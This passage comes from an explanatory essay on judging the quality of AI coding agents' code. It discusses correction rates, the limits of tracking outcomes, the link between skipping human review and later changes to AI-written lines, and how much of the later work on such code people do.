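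They also tested Xia and Miller's result on corrections. The relative rate was 0.68 when they identified corrections by keyword and 1.37 when they used language models, and neither figure was statistically significant. Agents' code from 2025 may well have needed more fixes than human code, but it is uncertain how many more. Newer agents are much more capable, so the gap may have changed.

Even a precise survival rate would be an incomplete measure of quality. The faulty comparison could last for years because few customers spend exactly 100, while a team might rewrite a good function next week because the shop has changed its discounts. Someone must also notice a bug before it is fixed, so a team that searches harder for bugs will record more fixes. Tracking later outcomes will therefore miss some of the same defects as review, although customers and live systems can expose faults that no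 reviewer would have found.

The same records give some reason to keep human review. In Xia and Miller's data, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with a rise of about 6% in the rate at which developers changed AI-written lines, relative to human-written lines. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways. The six project characteristics Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

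Outcomes are least helpful for choosing between designs, because a team sees the results of only the version it merged. The choice also affects the people who later change the code. Rahman and colleagues counted every kind of change and found that people made 88% of the later commits that modified AI-written code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also made 70% of the fixes to it, but fixes are only a small part of later work. As long as people do most of the later work, how easy they find the code to change is part of its quality, and tests don't measure that.
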